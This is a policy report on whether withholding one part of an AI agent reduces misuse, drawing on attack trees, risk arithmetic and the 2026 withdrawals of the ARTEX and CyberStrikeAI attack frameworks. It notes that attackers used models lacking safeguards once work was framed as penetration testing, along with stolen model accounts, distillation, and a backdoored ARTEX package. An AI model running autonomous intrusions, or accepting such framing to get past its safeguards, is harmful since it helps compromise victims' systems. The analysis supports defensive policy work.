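# Does withholding one component of an AI agent reduce misuse?

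## The parts of an AI agent and the ways to withhold one

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, using a language model and the ordinary software around it. Unlike a chatbot, which produces an answer and stops, an agent can search the web, run other programs, store notes and use the results in its next step. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the surrounding software "scaffolding". It is also called a "harness" or "agent framework".

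Developers build agents from separable components, so a developer who fears misuse can publish most of an agent and withhold one component, such as the model, the planner or a database of attack techniques. Withholding a component means keeping it from some or all outsiders. How well this works depends on how easily those outsiders can find or make a substitute, which is anything that does the missing component's job, whether a copy, a rival product or a home-made version.

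Most of the evidence on this comes from computer security, which has its own vocabulary. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and publicly listed ones are numbered in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one thorough test at $2,500 to $50,000, which partly explains why so many people are trying to automate the work. A tool is dual-use when it serves both harmless and harmful ends. Penetration-testing software is dual-use because a tester and a criminal follow much the same steps, and the main difference is whether the system's owner agreed.

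### One task, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether its own website runs software with publicly known flaws. An employee types the request into an agent as a single sentence.

The agent framework handles the employee's request first. It is ordinary code that mostly runs a loop. It assembles a block of text, sends it to the model, carries out whatever the model's reply calls for, adds the result to the text and repeats. The first block contains the request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools.

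The model is a large neural network that turns that text into more text. Its learned behaviour is stored in numerical parameters called weights. By itself it cannot open a web page, and it retains nothing from one call to the next, so the text that the framework sends has to contain everything the model needs.

A planner splits the goal into steps and revises them as results come in. Here the steps might be to list the software behind the website, find the version of each item, look up known flaws, check whether the fixes are in place and write a report. Some agents have separate code or a second model for this, while in others the planner is little more than an instruction to the main model. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 agent projects, mostly by reading their source code. Half used a style called ReAct, in which the model reasons about one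 step, acts and then reasons about the next. Another 35% drew up a plan first and then carried it out, and 15% broke the goal into nested plans. The ReAct group has hardly any separate planner to withhold.

For the first step, the model produces a short structured request that names a tool, in this case one that lists a website's software. The framework runs the tool and pastes the output into the next block of text. If a component is missing, a person can substitute for it, though slowly. Early systems lacked the link between model and tools. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how PentestGPT, one of the first such systems, could reason about a test only in text, so human operators had to run the commands and relay the results.

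If the tool returns forty items, the framework writes them to memory, which may be a file or a database, and retrieves only the relevant ones at each later step. Only three of Hu's 70 projects relied mainly on the model's context window. Sixteen kept files, and nineteen combined several methods.

Next, the agent looks for known flaws. The model has no record of vulnerabilities found after its training ended, so the agent searches a knowledge base, here a catalogue of published vulnerabilities, for each product and version. Fetching entries from the knowledge base is called retrieval, and a developer can withhold either retrieval or the knowledge base while leaving the other in place. The search returns two entries. One concerns an older version, so the agent drops it. The other matches, so the planner adds a step to check whether the supplier's fix is installed. It is not, and the model writes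 a report that advises an update.

He et al. list the phases of a full penetration test as reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a machine), lateral movement (getting from one machine to others) and reporting. The website check covers reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning and reporting. An agent that goes on to break in has the same kinds of components, but with different tools and a different knowledge base.

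### Why the components are interchangeable

The components in this example exchange text, so any model that can read a list of tools and write a request in the right format can replace the original model. The tool runs the same way whichever model wrote the request. Peng and colleagues relied on this when they ran 13 open-source penetration-testing frameworks on one model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, and in further experiments replaced it with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A substitute may not perform as well as the original, however. Within the same framework, different models planned differently and tended to use different tools, and Peng and colleagues concluded that a framework needs adapting to its model.

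Tools used to need a custom connection to each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a shared standard for making these connections. The Model Context Protocol architecture page describes three roles. A host is the application that the user sees, and it manages the conversation and the link to the model. A server provides access to a tool or data source. A client connects the two, and the host creates a separate client for each server. According to the design principles, servers "should be extremely easy to build", and no server can read the whole conversation or see into another server. A developer can therefore replace one server without changing the rest.

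The messages are simple. A sample request on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog calls a tool named "search" with one argument, the word "otters", and does not specify a particular search engine.

The standard has spread fast. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement reported 10,000 active servers, 97 million monthly downloads of the developer kits, and support in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. By July 2026 monthly downloads were close to half a billion. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole public registry in August 2026, where anyone can publish a server, and found 21,643 servers.

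That is a large stock of possible substitutes, but their quality varies. Of the 17,190 servers in Kraishan's census that gave a usable address for their source code, 2,548 pointed to a repository that no longer existed. Among the 14,353 servers whose code Kraishan could scan, about 7.6% had a serious weakness after a correction for false alarms. And 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name, a change that users' software never shows them. Anyone who replaces a withheld tool with one from this registry, including an attacker, pays nothing for it but must either check it or risk using it unchecked.

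Whole frameworks are also easy to get. Of the 70 projects in Hu's study, 67 were open source. Hu chose projects whose workings were open to inspection, so this share is weak evidence about the market as a whole, but it shows that someone who wants to build an agent has dozens of starting points. The most common way to organise tools, used in 24 projects, was an internal registry to which developers add tools. Ten projects organised their tools around MCP, and eight had tools fixed in the source code. If a project with fixed tools is open source, anyone can still replace them by making a fork (an independent copy that others go on developing) and editing it.

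Agents are only partly modular. Hu found that design choices tend to occur together. Files that persist between steps appeared in 85% of projects where a central agent hands work to specialised workers, compared with 20% of single-agent projects. Agents that divide work this way have to share partial results, so anyone who removes or replaces their memory will probably have to rework other parts too.

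### Four forms of withholding

A developer can withhold a component by never releasing it, withdrawing it after release, offering it only as a hosted service, or limiting it to vetted users. These methods can overlap, and the main difference for misuse is whether other people get copies. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Copies first leave the developer at the fifth level, where anyone can download the weights.

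If a developer never releases a component, outsiders have no copy of it unless someone steals or leaks it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. However, a snapshot of the source code for one framework, Anthropic's closed coding agent Claude Code, did leak, which is partly why Hu could include it.

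Withdrawing a component after release leaves copies in circulation, because people have already downloaded it and some will have posted it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues write that model weights cannot be recalled wholesale. They still see some use in removing weights from hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which they call a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a rehosted or locally stored copy. The original developer also stops supplying updates. This matters a lot for a knowledge base of current vulnerabilities, which goes out of date quickly, but less for a planner.

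With a hosted service, the component stays on the provider's machines, and users send requests and receive results. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the provider can then monitor use, limit its rate, check who the users are and block them at any time. The provider loses these powers once the model runs on someone else's hardware. Still, thieves can take the keys that identify paying customers. Users can also collect enough of the model's outputs to train a second model to imitate it, a technique called distillation, which gives them a substitute without a copy of the original. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

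A developer who limits a component to vetted users can give them accounts on a hosted service, which leaves them no copies, or let them download it. With downloads, every customer has a copy, and one careless or dishonest customer is enough to put the component into general circulation. Solaiman and colleagues note that background checks are difficult, and that a developer who admits only certain kinds of expert may shut out people whose contributions nobody foresaw.

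### Available and accessible

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability from accessibility, which people often confuse. A component is available to people if its developer has released it to them, and accessible if they also have what they need to use it. The researchers divide access into resourcing (mainly hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill the component requires) and utility (whether its qualities, such as the languages it handles, suit the user's purpose).

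A component can be available without being easily accessible. Anyone can download the weights (trained parameters) of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, but running it locally took at least eight specialised processors, which Solaiman and colleagues estimated would cost $200,000 or more before servers. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights, but anyone with an account could use the model through a web page. GPT-4 was therefore much easier to use for a person with bad intentions and little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that good interfaces help such people along with everyone else. Accessibility can also change without any new decision about the original component. In early 2025, small distilled versions of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 could already run on a personal computer.

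Hardware is a barrier mostly for models. Planners, memory systems and knowledge bases consist largely of code and text, and Hu's threshold for including a project was only about 500 lines of code. Obtaining a working substitute for one of these components takes mainly skill and time.

A missing component can look more important than it is. ARTEX, one of the attack frameworks withdrawn in autumn 2026, does not include a model and does nothing without one. But people can buy access to a model by the request or download one for free, so the gap is a small obstacle to anyone who can connect one. A component that few people know how to build and nobody sells might be a serious obstacle, even if it is a minor part of the agent. Switching a component off and watching the agent fail shows that the component was doing something, but a proper test of whether withholding it matters has to let people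 look for a replacement first and then measure how much misuse remains. The result may differ for a curious beginner, a criminal group and a state intelligence service, because they differ in how much they can spend on a substitute and how long they can wait for one.

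## When removing one part should reduce misuse

Withholding a component fully prevents a harm only if every way of causing it requires that component and nobody can get a substitute. Few components meet both conditions. Withholding one usually makes misuse harder for some people but not for others, so the benefit depends on how much misuse remains.

### Routes to the same goal

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to map an attack as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it as branches below. Branches joined by OR are alternatives, while branches joined by AND are steps the attacker must all complete. In Schneier's example, a thief can get into a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or installing it badly in the first place. To overhear the combination, however, the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say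 it aloud.

Costs are calculated from the bottom of the tree up. A set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one, and a set of required steps costs their sum. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person better, so that the bribe quadruples to $80,000, the thief switches to threats and the cost of opening the safe only triples, to $60,000.

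The same arithmetic applies to an agent. In the tree below, which uses invented prices, someone wants to run an automated attack.

- Run the attack (needs both)
  - A model and tools: $1,000
  - A planner (any one of these)
    - The original planner: free while it is public
    - A rival planner: $500 to adapt
    - A home-made planner: $5,000
    - A human expert who plans by hand: $20,000

While the original planner is public, the attack costs $1,000. If its developer withdraws it, an attacker who knows of the rival planner pays $1,500. An attacker who has to write a planner pays $6,000, and one who cannot write code pays $21,000. The extra money is the substitution cost, which in real cases also includes time and skill. A criminal group that expects to earn $100,000 will pay any of these prices, while a bored student may not pay even $1,500.

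An attack tree also shows whether a component is indispensable. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a minimal attack as a set of steps that succeeds but fails if any one of them is missing. In its example, a thief who wants a PIN can steal the victim's notebook or intercept transactions that use weak encryption. These two minimal attacks have no step in common, so blocking a step in one leaves the other intact. Removing a single step stops the thief only if every minimal attack includes that step.

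Real intrusions may have no step that every attack requires. *How hard can it be?* (2024) includes a tree for the opening stage of a hacking campaign called Wocao. The tree has three minimal attacks, with no step common to all three. Two use a single vulnerability each, and the third combines two other steps.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "bottleneck capabilities" for those that most directly determine whether someone can bring about a given harm. Enriched uranium is the classic physical bottleneck. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that this bottleneck made nuclear non-proliferation at least somewhat enforceable, and that AI has no equivalent. Most agent components are code and text, so they are unlikely to be bottlenecks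 unless few people know how to build them.

An analyst who leaves a branch out of an attack tree will overestimate what withholding achieves. Schneier advises analysts to show their tree to someone else, who may think of attacks they missed, and to repeat this over several months if necessary. Analysts can also underestimate the effect of withholding, because they normally assume that attackers pick the best branch open to them, and real attackers may not know that branch exists.

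### How much misuse remains

Suppose that attacks succeed with probability p₀ when the attacker has the component, p₁ without it and p₂ with a substitute. After the developer withholds the component, a share s of attempts has the substitute. The new success rate is the average of p₂ and p₁, weighted by s. Dividing it by the old rate gives the share of misuse that remains:

remaining misuse = [s·p₂ + (1 − s)·p₁] / p₀

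Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time with the component, 10% without it and 45% with a slightly worse substitute.

| Share of attempts with the substitute (s) | Success rate | Reduction in misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 17% | 66% |
| 90% | 41.5% | 17% |
| 100% | 45% | 10% |

The top row is the reduction one would estimate from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the change in performance. An ablation gives p₀ and p₁ but not s or p₂, so in this example a result of 80% is compatible with a true reduction anywhere between 80% and 10%. If the substitute were better than the original, misuse could rise.

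The share s also changes over time. Suppose that nobody has a substitute at first, and then someone publishes a copy that everyone can use. If the copy appears after one month, misuse falls by 80% for one month and by 10% for the other eleven, which averages about 16% over the first year if attackers are equally active throughout. If it appears after six months, the average is 45% under the same assumption. After the first year, the reduction is 10% in either case.

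### Whose attempts count

The estimate of s should be the share of attempts made by attackers who can get a substitute, not the share of attackers who can, because some people attack far more often than others. If 10 out of 100 attackers have a substitute and make 70% of the attempts, then s is 70% and, with the same success rates as before, the reduction is 31%. Counting attackers instead would put s at 10% and overstate the reduction as 73%.

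Attempts also differ in the damage they would do. If each attempt by the ten well-equipped attackers would cause three times as much harm as one by anybody else, those ten account for 87.5% of the potential harm, and the reduction in harm is 19%. In reality, success rates would differ too, since people who can build a missing component are probably better attackers without it. A careful estimate would apply the formula to each group separately and add up the harm.

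Attackers do not each have to pay the full cost of replacing the withheld component, either. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and they argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one of them. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to download. The same holds for a missing planner. If one programmer spends $20,000 on a replacement and posts it online, everyone else only has to find it and check that it works.

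Public replacements can come from people who don't want to attack anyone. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it was concerned that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recount how two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Their release also meant that such an actor no longer needed to replicate the model.

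In one example from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), the missing component was tiny. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text because its replies were often offensive. Users could find substitute code online. Shevlane concludes that selective disclosure has no "sweet spot" for this kind of technology, because users either know too little to run it or know enough to run it for any purpose. He allows that people determined enough to find the missing code might, on average, be more responsible, but he still calls this a very imprecise form of control.

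Some replacements stay private, because a criminal group that builds its own planner may keep it or sell it to only a few buyers. In that case, s rises only by the share of attempts that the group and its buyers make, and most other attackers are no better off.

### Would attackers get it anyway?

Shevlane and Dafoe asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, and much of their argument also applies to components. One central issue is what they call "counterfactual possession", meaning that the attacker would acquire the knowledge even if the researchers did not publish it. Attackers might discover it themselves, get it from one another or read it in somebody else's publication.

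Would-be misusers also have to understand what they get and have the resources to apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect publication to help most those in a middle "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A state intelligence service that can build the component itself has an s close to 100%, and a complete beginner may have a low p₀ even with the component. Withholding it has little effect on either.

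Who is affected by withholding a component depends on which component it is. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps less capable people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. Trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. If an exploit is simple enough for beginners to run, withholding it could affect many people.

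Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers. A state may be able to reproduce the work itself, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power. They also reject the common defence that another group will soon publish the same thing. Instead, they tell researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

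That advice is compatible with the formula, in which a copy published by anyone raises s, because the two apply to different decisions. A developer predicting the effect of withdrawing one planner has to count the rival planners that are already public. A profession choosing a norm for all its members cannot treat their releases as fixed, because the norm would change them. If all developers release because they expect the others to, their own decisions make that expectation correct.

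In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) approach the same issue through marginal risk, the extra risk a release poses to society compared with closed models or technology that already existed. The reduction in risk from withholding a component equals the marginal risk of releasing it. In the invented example with s = 90%, releasing the component would raise the success rate from 41.5% to 50%, so the marginal risk is an increase in misuse of about a fifth.

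To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues first identify the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without the release. Next they look for evidence of added risk and ask how easily society could defend against it. Finally, they state their assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

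In their two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop was an older substitute, but it took skill, whereas non-experts could easily use an open model that someone had adapted to depict a specific person. So a substitute existed in both cases, and the difference lay largely in how hard it was to use. The judgement about software flaws applies to the models of early 2024. In the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk.

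Marginal risk also depends on the baseline used to measure it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline with only 2023-level technology from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, each new model can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each raise the total risk by 5%, it ends up 63% higher. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines, which makes such a rise hard to notice.

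Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to judging their own risk against that of competitors. A company might, for example, weaken its safeguards once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues argue that for this to leave misuse unchanged, attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold and the other two questionable. A developer who argues that withholding a component is pointless because a substitute exists relies on the same conditions.

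### The cost to legitimate users

Even a large reduction in misuse may not justify withholding a component that many people use for good purposes. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe a three-stage "Misuse Chain" in which a person acquires the capability, uses it and causes harm, and then faces the response. Withholding a component acts on the first stage. Spam filters and software patches limit the harm at the second, and prosecution belongs to the third.

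In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene at the later stages, because more is known by then about what a person is doing. A request for the best ways to hack a network may come from a criminal or from a tester hired by the network's owner, and a developer often cannot tell which. Restrictions on capabilities therefore tend to hinder good uses along with bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell consider such restrictions most justified when the potential harm is especially large, when other measures do not work well enough alone, or when the restriction can be targeted.

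They express the trade-off as two ratios. The value ratio is the harm from misuse divided by the benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the percentage by which a measure reduces that harm divided by the percentage by which it reduces that benefit. If the product of the two ratios is greater than 1, the measure prevents more harm than the benefit it removes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a component does ten times as much good as harm, and that legitimate users lose 5% of the benefit when it is withheld. With s = 20%, misuse falls by 66% and the product is 0.1 × (66/5), or 1.32, so withholding is worthwhile. If more attackers have a substitute, so that s = 90%, but nothing else changes, misuse falls by only 17%. The product is then 0.34, and legitimate users lose about three times as much as potential victims gain. Legitimate users can look for substitutes too,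 which limits their loss, though a hospital's security team is probably less willing than a criminal to run an unchecked copy from an unknown source.

When the potential harm is extreme, a component may be worth withholding even if it is easy to replace. Anderljung and Hazell discuss two researchers who turned a drug-discovery system towards toxic molecules. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 candidates. The researchers had built the system from public data and software, so others could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell still favour keeping such systems behind a controlled service, because this would reduce the number of people capable of misuse. They expect measures outside AI, such as screening orders at chemical synthesis companies, to matter even more. An attacker needs both the design and the ingredients, which an attack tree shows as an AND, so a defender does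 best to restrict whichever is harder to replace.

### Friction and delay

The formula compares success rates and leaves out people who stop trying. Suppose that 50 of 100 attempts succeed while the component is public. After the developer withdraws it, everyone who continues uses a copy, and 45% of their attempts succeed. If nobody gives up, misuse falls by 10%. If 30 of the 100 attempts are never made, because people haven't heard of the copy or don't bother to install it, there are 31.5 successes instead of 50, and misuse falls by 37%. People giving up in this way could account for most of the benefit of withdrawing a component that anyone determined can still find.

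Data are needed to determine how many people give up. Williams and colleagues think that switching between models is probably easy in most cases, but that moving from a hosted model to one that users must run themselves can be hard. The added difficulty also deters some legitimate users. A teacher or a volunteer who maintains free software may abandon a tool sooner than a criminal who expects to profit from it.

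The second argument for friction is that it gives defenders time. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of reproducing a fixed capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it, so attempts to permanently prevent its spread will fail or become very intrusive. She calls the period before the capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and supports limited restrictions that lengthen it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise expect limits on the spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urge more work on reducing the damage from that spread.

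Estimates of the buffer before a capability becomes widely available depend on what people measure. Toner writes that a high-end gaming chip can often run a task that needed a world-class computing cluster a couple of years earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A planner or a knowledge base needs little special hardware, so the delay depends mainly on how soon somebody with the right skills decides to rebuild it.

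The value of those months depends on what defenders can do with them. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a supplier can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks, published by a researcher in 2003, that could be fully fixed only by replacing the lock systems. A few months would have achieved little there. Defenders may also need the withheld component to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools for finding software flaws were freely available for years and became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

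Restrictions burden legitimate users for as long as they last, while the benefit shrinks as copies spread. This favours a limited head start for defenders over an open-ended ban. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through a hosted service, and the weights became public only after the safety evaluations.

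## ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI: attack frameworks withdrawn after release

In autumn 2026 the owners of two penetration-testing frameworks took them offline because attackers were using them to break into other people's systems. The developer of ARTEX withdrew it in October, about ten weeks after publishing it, and the security company ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI in November. Until then anyone could download either one without vetting. Both owners withheld the agent framework, including the planner, memory and tool connections. Attackers supplied their own models.

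### ARTEX from July to October 2026

A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), which cites Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, for the date. Autumn-27 had already written ScopeSentry, a popular program that lists the computers and services an organisation exposes online. ARTEX adds AI agents to that kind of scanning. The user enters a target and an objective. The agents then share their findings and can work around the clock with little supervision, as Sabin explains in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (2026).

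ARTEX relies on an external model. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models it works with. Attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which the FBI attributes to the models' balance of capabilities, fairly low price and lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) reports that some attackers ran ARTEX using stolen model accounts. The section on Claude Mythos also covers how attackers obtain models.

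On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike described an attacker who had used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions, apparently for money. The FBI says the thefts exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike found the operation partly because the attacker had left working files in a public web directory. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that Censys later found those files had been visible since mid-August. So the attacker was active about three weeks after ARTEX was released, seven weeks before the public heard of it.

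In another campaign, attackers compromised a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and used it to target more than 2,250 customer accounts. It is unclear how many they got into. One version of the FBI's alert says the compromise "enabled access" to those customers, while the version reprinted in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. Microsoft investigated and found that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

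In a statement dated 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report, the developer Autumn-27 denied any part in the attacks, said that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing, and announced that it would receive no more updates and become closed source. The public repository disappeared at about the same time. GitHub shows the same "not found" page for deleted and private repositories, so outsiders cannot tell whether Autumn-27 still has the code there.

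### The copies that remained

An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The original had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars in ten weeks, so the copy attracted far more attention. A star or a fork takes one click, though, and does not mean that anyone ran the software.

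The translation was also easier to use for people who read English but not Chinese, so the component became more accessible after its developer withdrew it. Somebody might have translated it anyway, and the speed of the translation suggests that the work had started before the withdrawal.

Autumn-27 had little power to stop this, because the developer had published ARTEX under the AGPL, an open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code if they follow its terms. People who had downloaded it could legally keep sharing it. Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media contacted several of them, and one gave the reply that became the headline of his article, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (2026). Fortra, which sells the attack-simulation program Cobalt Strike, has had a stronger position because the copies it pursues are stolen.

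Bengio and colleagues regard removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. ARTEX was a poor test of this because only the original disappeared. The translation was still on GitHub in late November, so anyone searching the site for ARTEX would have found a working version. If GitHub had removed the copies as well, casual users would have had to look elsewhere, though the code would still have circulated.

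By the time the FBI issued its alert, five weeks after the withdrawal, forks, archived copies and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO were in circulation. The FBI does not name the seller of ARTEX PRO. ReversingLabs, a company that analyses software for hidden threats, examined 184 compiled copies and sorted them into 11 fork families built on the same core. Some had new names, and others displayed an innocuous page title to avoid notice. The number of families indicates how many groups were adapting ARTEX, but not how many people were using it, since a family may have one user or thousands.

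The shared core suggests that adapting ARTEX took much less work than building a planner from scratch. Using an exact copy required no development work, only finding it and deciding whether to trust it.

### Counting installations

Operators run ARTEX on their own servers and control it through a web page called a console. Many leave the console open to the internet, so scanning companies can count the exposed consoles.

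Censys found 1,465 machines with an exposed console in early November, as Lake reported in *ARTEX* (2026). About 650 belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate deployments. At least 155 were also running a tool that is common in attacks, such as Cobalt Strike. This may indicate criminal use, but professional testers use some of the same tools. Censys expects the true number of installations to be higher, because ARTEX works with its console hidden. The FBI's alert gives a figure of over 1,600 for early November.

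A count from a single date can show that people were still using ARTEX four weeks after the withdrawal, but not whether use had risen or fallen. Answering that requires figures from before 8 October, and the security company Intezer has published some. Its researchers searched archived scans from 1 June to 24 November for the small icon that every version of the console displays, including the translation and the renamed forks. They found 8,427 consoles, of which 831 first appeared before the withdrawal and 7,596 after it.

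The Hacker News reports weekly counts for August and for the period after the withdrawal. The middle row below is an average calculated from the totals.

| Period | New consoles per week |
|---|---|
| August | fewer than 10 |
| 1 September to 8 October | about 150 |
| After 8 October | 900 to 1,300 |

Installations did not fall after the withdrawal, but the withdrawal did not necessarily make them rise. CrowdStrike's report had brought ARTEX its first wide publicity only one day earlier. The publicity continued, and on 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, people forked the English translation about every two minutes.

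Growth was also steep before the withdrawal. The number of new consoles rose at least fourteenfold between August and the following five and a half weeks, and then seven- to eightfold. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been more consoles by late November than Intezer found. New software rarely grows that fast for long, so the shortfall is weak evidence that the withdrawal slowed adoption, but the raw increase also proves little about the withdrawal's effect. A fair comparison would need a similar framework that received the same publicity and stayed online.

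The number of consoles also differs from the number of attackers. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. Many consoles belonged to researchers and to "red teams", the staff or contractors who attack an organisation with its permission. News of a dangerous tool prompts these people to install it. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, though 1,458 lasted a month or more, and about 4,200 were online in the final week.

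A count of successful break-ins before and after 8 October would be much more informative, but nobody has published one. Individual cases show that misuse continued. CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX against more than 200 organisations over 11 days in October, and in November the developer platform Railway and the blockchain company Chainstack reported attacks that involved it. Victims and security companies often take weeks to discover and describe an intrusion, so the dates of their reports don't reliably show when attacks became more or less frequent.

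### Tampered and unmaintained copies

Somebody hid a backdoor in a ready-to-run ARTEX package on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, according to YAC News's description of a 6 November research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The backdoor gave outsiders control of the computer running the package. The package had about 9,000 downloads, and 62 internet-facing installations were running the tampered version between 2 and 4 November.

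Those two figures differ so much partly because one person or automated system can download a package many times, and many people who download a program never run it for long or expose it to the internet. The 62 installations are equal to about 4% of the exposed machines that Censys counted at around the same time. Even if the backdoor had stopped every operator in that group, more than 90% of the visible installations would have kept running. The Cloud Security Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

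Two security teams have shown that a system under attack by ARTEX can run code on the attacker's side, in the part of the installation that stores passwords and keys (The Hacker News, *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked*, 2026). In one demonstration, Kevin Joensen of the firm Baldur Security set ARTEX to attack his company's website, tricked it into treating its own console as part of the target, and took control of the console (Joensen, *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, 2026).

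The withdrawal removed the person best placed to fix these flaws, though it did not create them. If the original project were still running, Autumn-27 could release one fix for everyone. Now each fork has to make its own. At least one fork advertises itself as continuously maintained, so some users will probably get fixes and others won't. Beginners face more of the risk because they are more likely to run the first version they find, while a skilled attacker can read the code and correct it.

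Lack of maintenance may otherwise take a long time to make a framework less effective, since a framework goes out of date more slowly than a knowledge base of current vulnerabilities. ARTEX also accepts new models, so an operator who connects a better one next year could get better results from code that nobody has updated since October.

### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI does a similar job to ARTEX and had several times as many GitHub stars as the original ARTEX. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September 2026. An archived copy of its GitHub page from 10 October shows more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The page carried an instruction to run the tool only on systems users owned or had permission to test.

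Attackers still used CyberStrikeAI. In November, the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America in which attackers broke in by other means, then used the framework to go from exploring a victim's Windows network to controlling all of it. In that campaign, the framework replaced human labour in the later phases of an attack.

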